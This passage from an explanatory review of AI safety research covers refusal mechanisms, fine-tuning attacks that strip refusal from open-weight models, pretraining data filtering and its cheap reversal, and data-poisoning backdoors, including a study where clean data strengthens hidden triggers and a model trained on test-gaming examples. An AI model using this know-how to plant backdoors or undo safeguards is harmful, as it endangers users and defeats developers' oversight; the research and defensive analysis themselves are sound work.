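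Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, some of them almost unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect on refusal and over-refusal, apparently because they share a common core. *Minionese* (2026) summarises other studies that found separate mechanisms for judging a request harmful and for refusing it, which helps explain why a probe might catch some jailbreaks that the model does not refuse. A probe offers no protection when someone else runs the model, because they can leave the probe out.

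### Can open-weight models resist tampering?

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can also undo refusal, sometimes by accident when a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, most of which harden the model before its release. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%.

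For every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how willing, specific and convincing harmful answers are. The limit on lost ability matters because, without it, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but may have been too damaged to help much. The usual post-training did not reliably make tampering harder. Hossain and colleagues found signs that it had opposite effects on resistance in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

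Published defences often look much stronger in their own papers than in independent tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers reporting resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defence lasted only several hundred when other researchers attacked it. Nasr and colleagues found the same gap when they retested defences against jailbreaks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes using stronger attacks during training, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences erode as an attacker keeps training.

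### Filtering what a model learns

Developers can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, which leaves less for an attacker to uncover. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The models kept their useful abilities, but their advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by only a third.

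*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports better results against tampering. Researchers from EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford filtered out text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, whereas earlier defences had struggled to last more than a few dozen. UK AISI describes filtering as potentially more than ten times as effective as defences added after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, which is a serious limitation for an agent that can search the web.

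Ten thousand steps are also inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker could reverse the filtering in those models in about ten hours on one high-end processor, for roughly $50. This assumes that the attacker has suitable data and the skill to use it, either of which may be harder to get than the computing time.

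Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, studied training-data filtering in protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences much as chat models are trained on text. These models don't converse or refuse requests. Developers usually release their weights, so filtering is one of the few safeguards available. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the data.

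Larger models generally predict the effects of mutations better, but filtered models made only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins, compared with 99% on non-viral ones. The protection was uneven across virus families, with most of the lost ability concerning retroviruses and almost no change for some other families.

The effect of filtering also didn't last, because fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. A model 20 times as large needed at least 30 times as much computation to recover, so the safeguard becomes harder to reverse with scale, though from a very low starting point. In October 2026, UK AISI described filtering in these models as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The result may not carry over exactly to chat models, but the estimate for *Deep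 Ignorance* suggests the cost is similarly low there. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered biological model's hidden layers, so an attacker may have less to restore than the filtering suggests.

Another approach concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so the developer can delete that part before release and keep a complete version for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues mention this as an advantage over filtering, which produces only one version, but they did not test how well the approach withstands fine-tuning.

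For now, the most direct safeguard against tampering is to keep the weights of the most dangerous models private and protect them from theft. This only delays attackers' access to similar abilities. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Scale AI's test of cyber misuse suggested that some open-weight models need little tampering anyway. Attackers can also split a task, giving the difficult part to a closed model and the harmful part to an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

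### Backdoors in the training data

An attacker without access to the weights may still be able to influence them through the training data. Much of that data comes from the public web, parts of which anyone can edit. Poisoning means planting harmful examples there. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers, from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million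 to 13 billion parameters and tried to make them write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, as one earlier study assumed, poisoning that model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Besides backdoors that produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues created more dangerous ones that switch off refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data in which harmful requests with a trigger received harmful answers. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The Llama model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary refusal test would have missed the backdoor.

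It is less clear whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive a company's later safety training. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, and in one of their experiments a backdoor gradually weakened as the model trained further on clean data. Their largest model was also much smaller than today's leading ones. The comparisons used in reinforcement learning may be harder to poison than documents. In an older study of human feedback, attackers who controlled less than about 5% of the comparisons failed to create a universal backdoor. Anthropic's first collection had 86,000 comparisons, so 5% of it would be 4,300.

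### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data that gets through, rather than dilute it. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

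The explanation they propose is fairly intuitive. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so the model can't tell which one goes with German, and training tends to link German to the task. Clean lists without the name or the German influence rule out the task, which leaves the name. In a simple statistical model of this process, the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when a later chat prompt contains the trigger is

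L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
- a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The trigger is only one word, so c is much larger.

With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. The formula does not explain why one model learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

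The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test, each with a request to do so in the system prompt. Given the same prompt afterwards, the model produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the training data consisted of such examples and the rest was clean, the rate was 15.7% with that prompt and 4.5% with an ordinary one.

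The study used small models and poisoned data that the researchers made themselves, so it doesn't show that anyone could do this to a frontier model. It does undermine the precaution of training a test model on a supplier's data alone, because a developer might find nothing wrong and then create the backdoor by mixing that data with its own.

Refusal training might even help a model learn to treat harmful requests differently when they contain a trigger. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, each poisoned example had a counterpart in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. If Clarke and colleagues' explanation is right, such refusals could help a model learn to comply only when the trigger is present, though neither group tested this.

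Most safeguards against poisoning therefore lie outside refusal training. Developers can check where data comes from, filter it, and search the model for triggers after it has trained on the full mixture. Classifiers that read a model's outputs could still catch some of what a backdoor releases in the subjects they cover. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that reveal each example's source, such as templates and tags, before combining data from several sources, but they have not yet tested whether this works.
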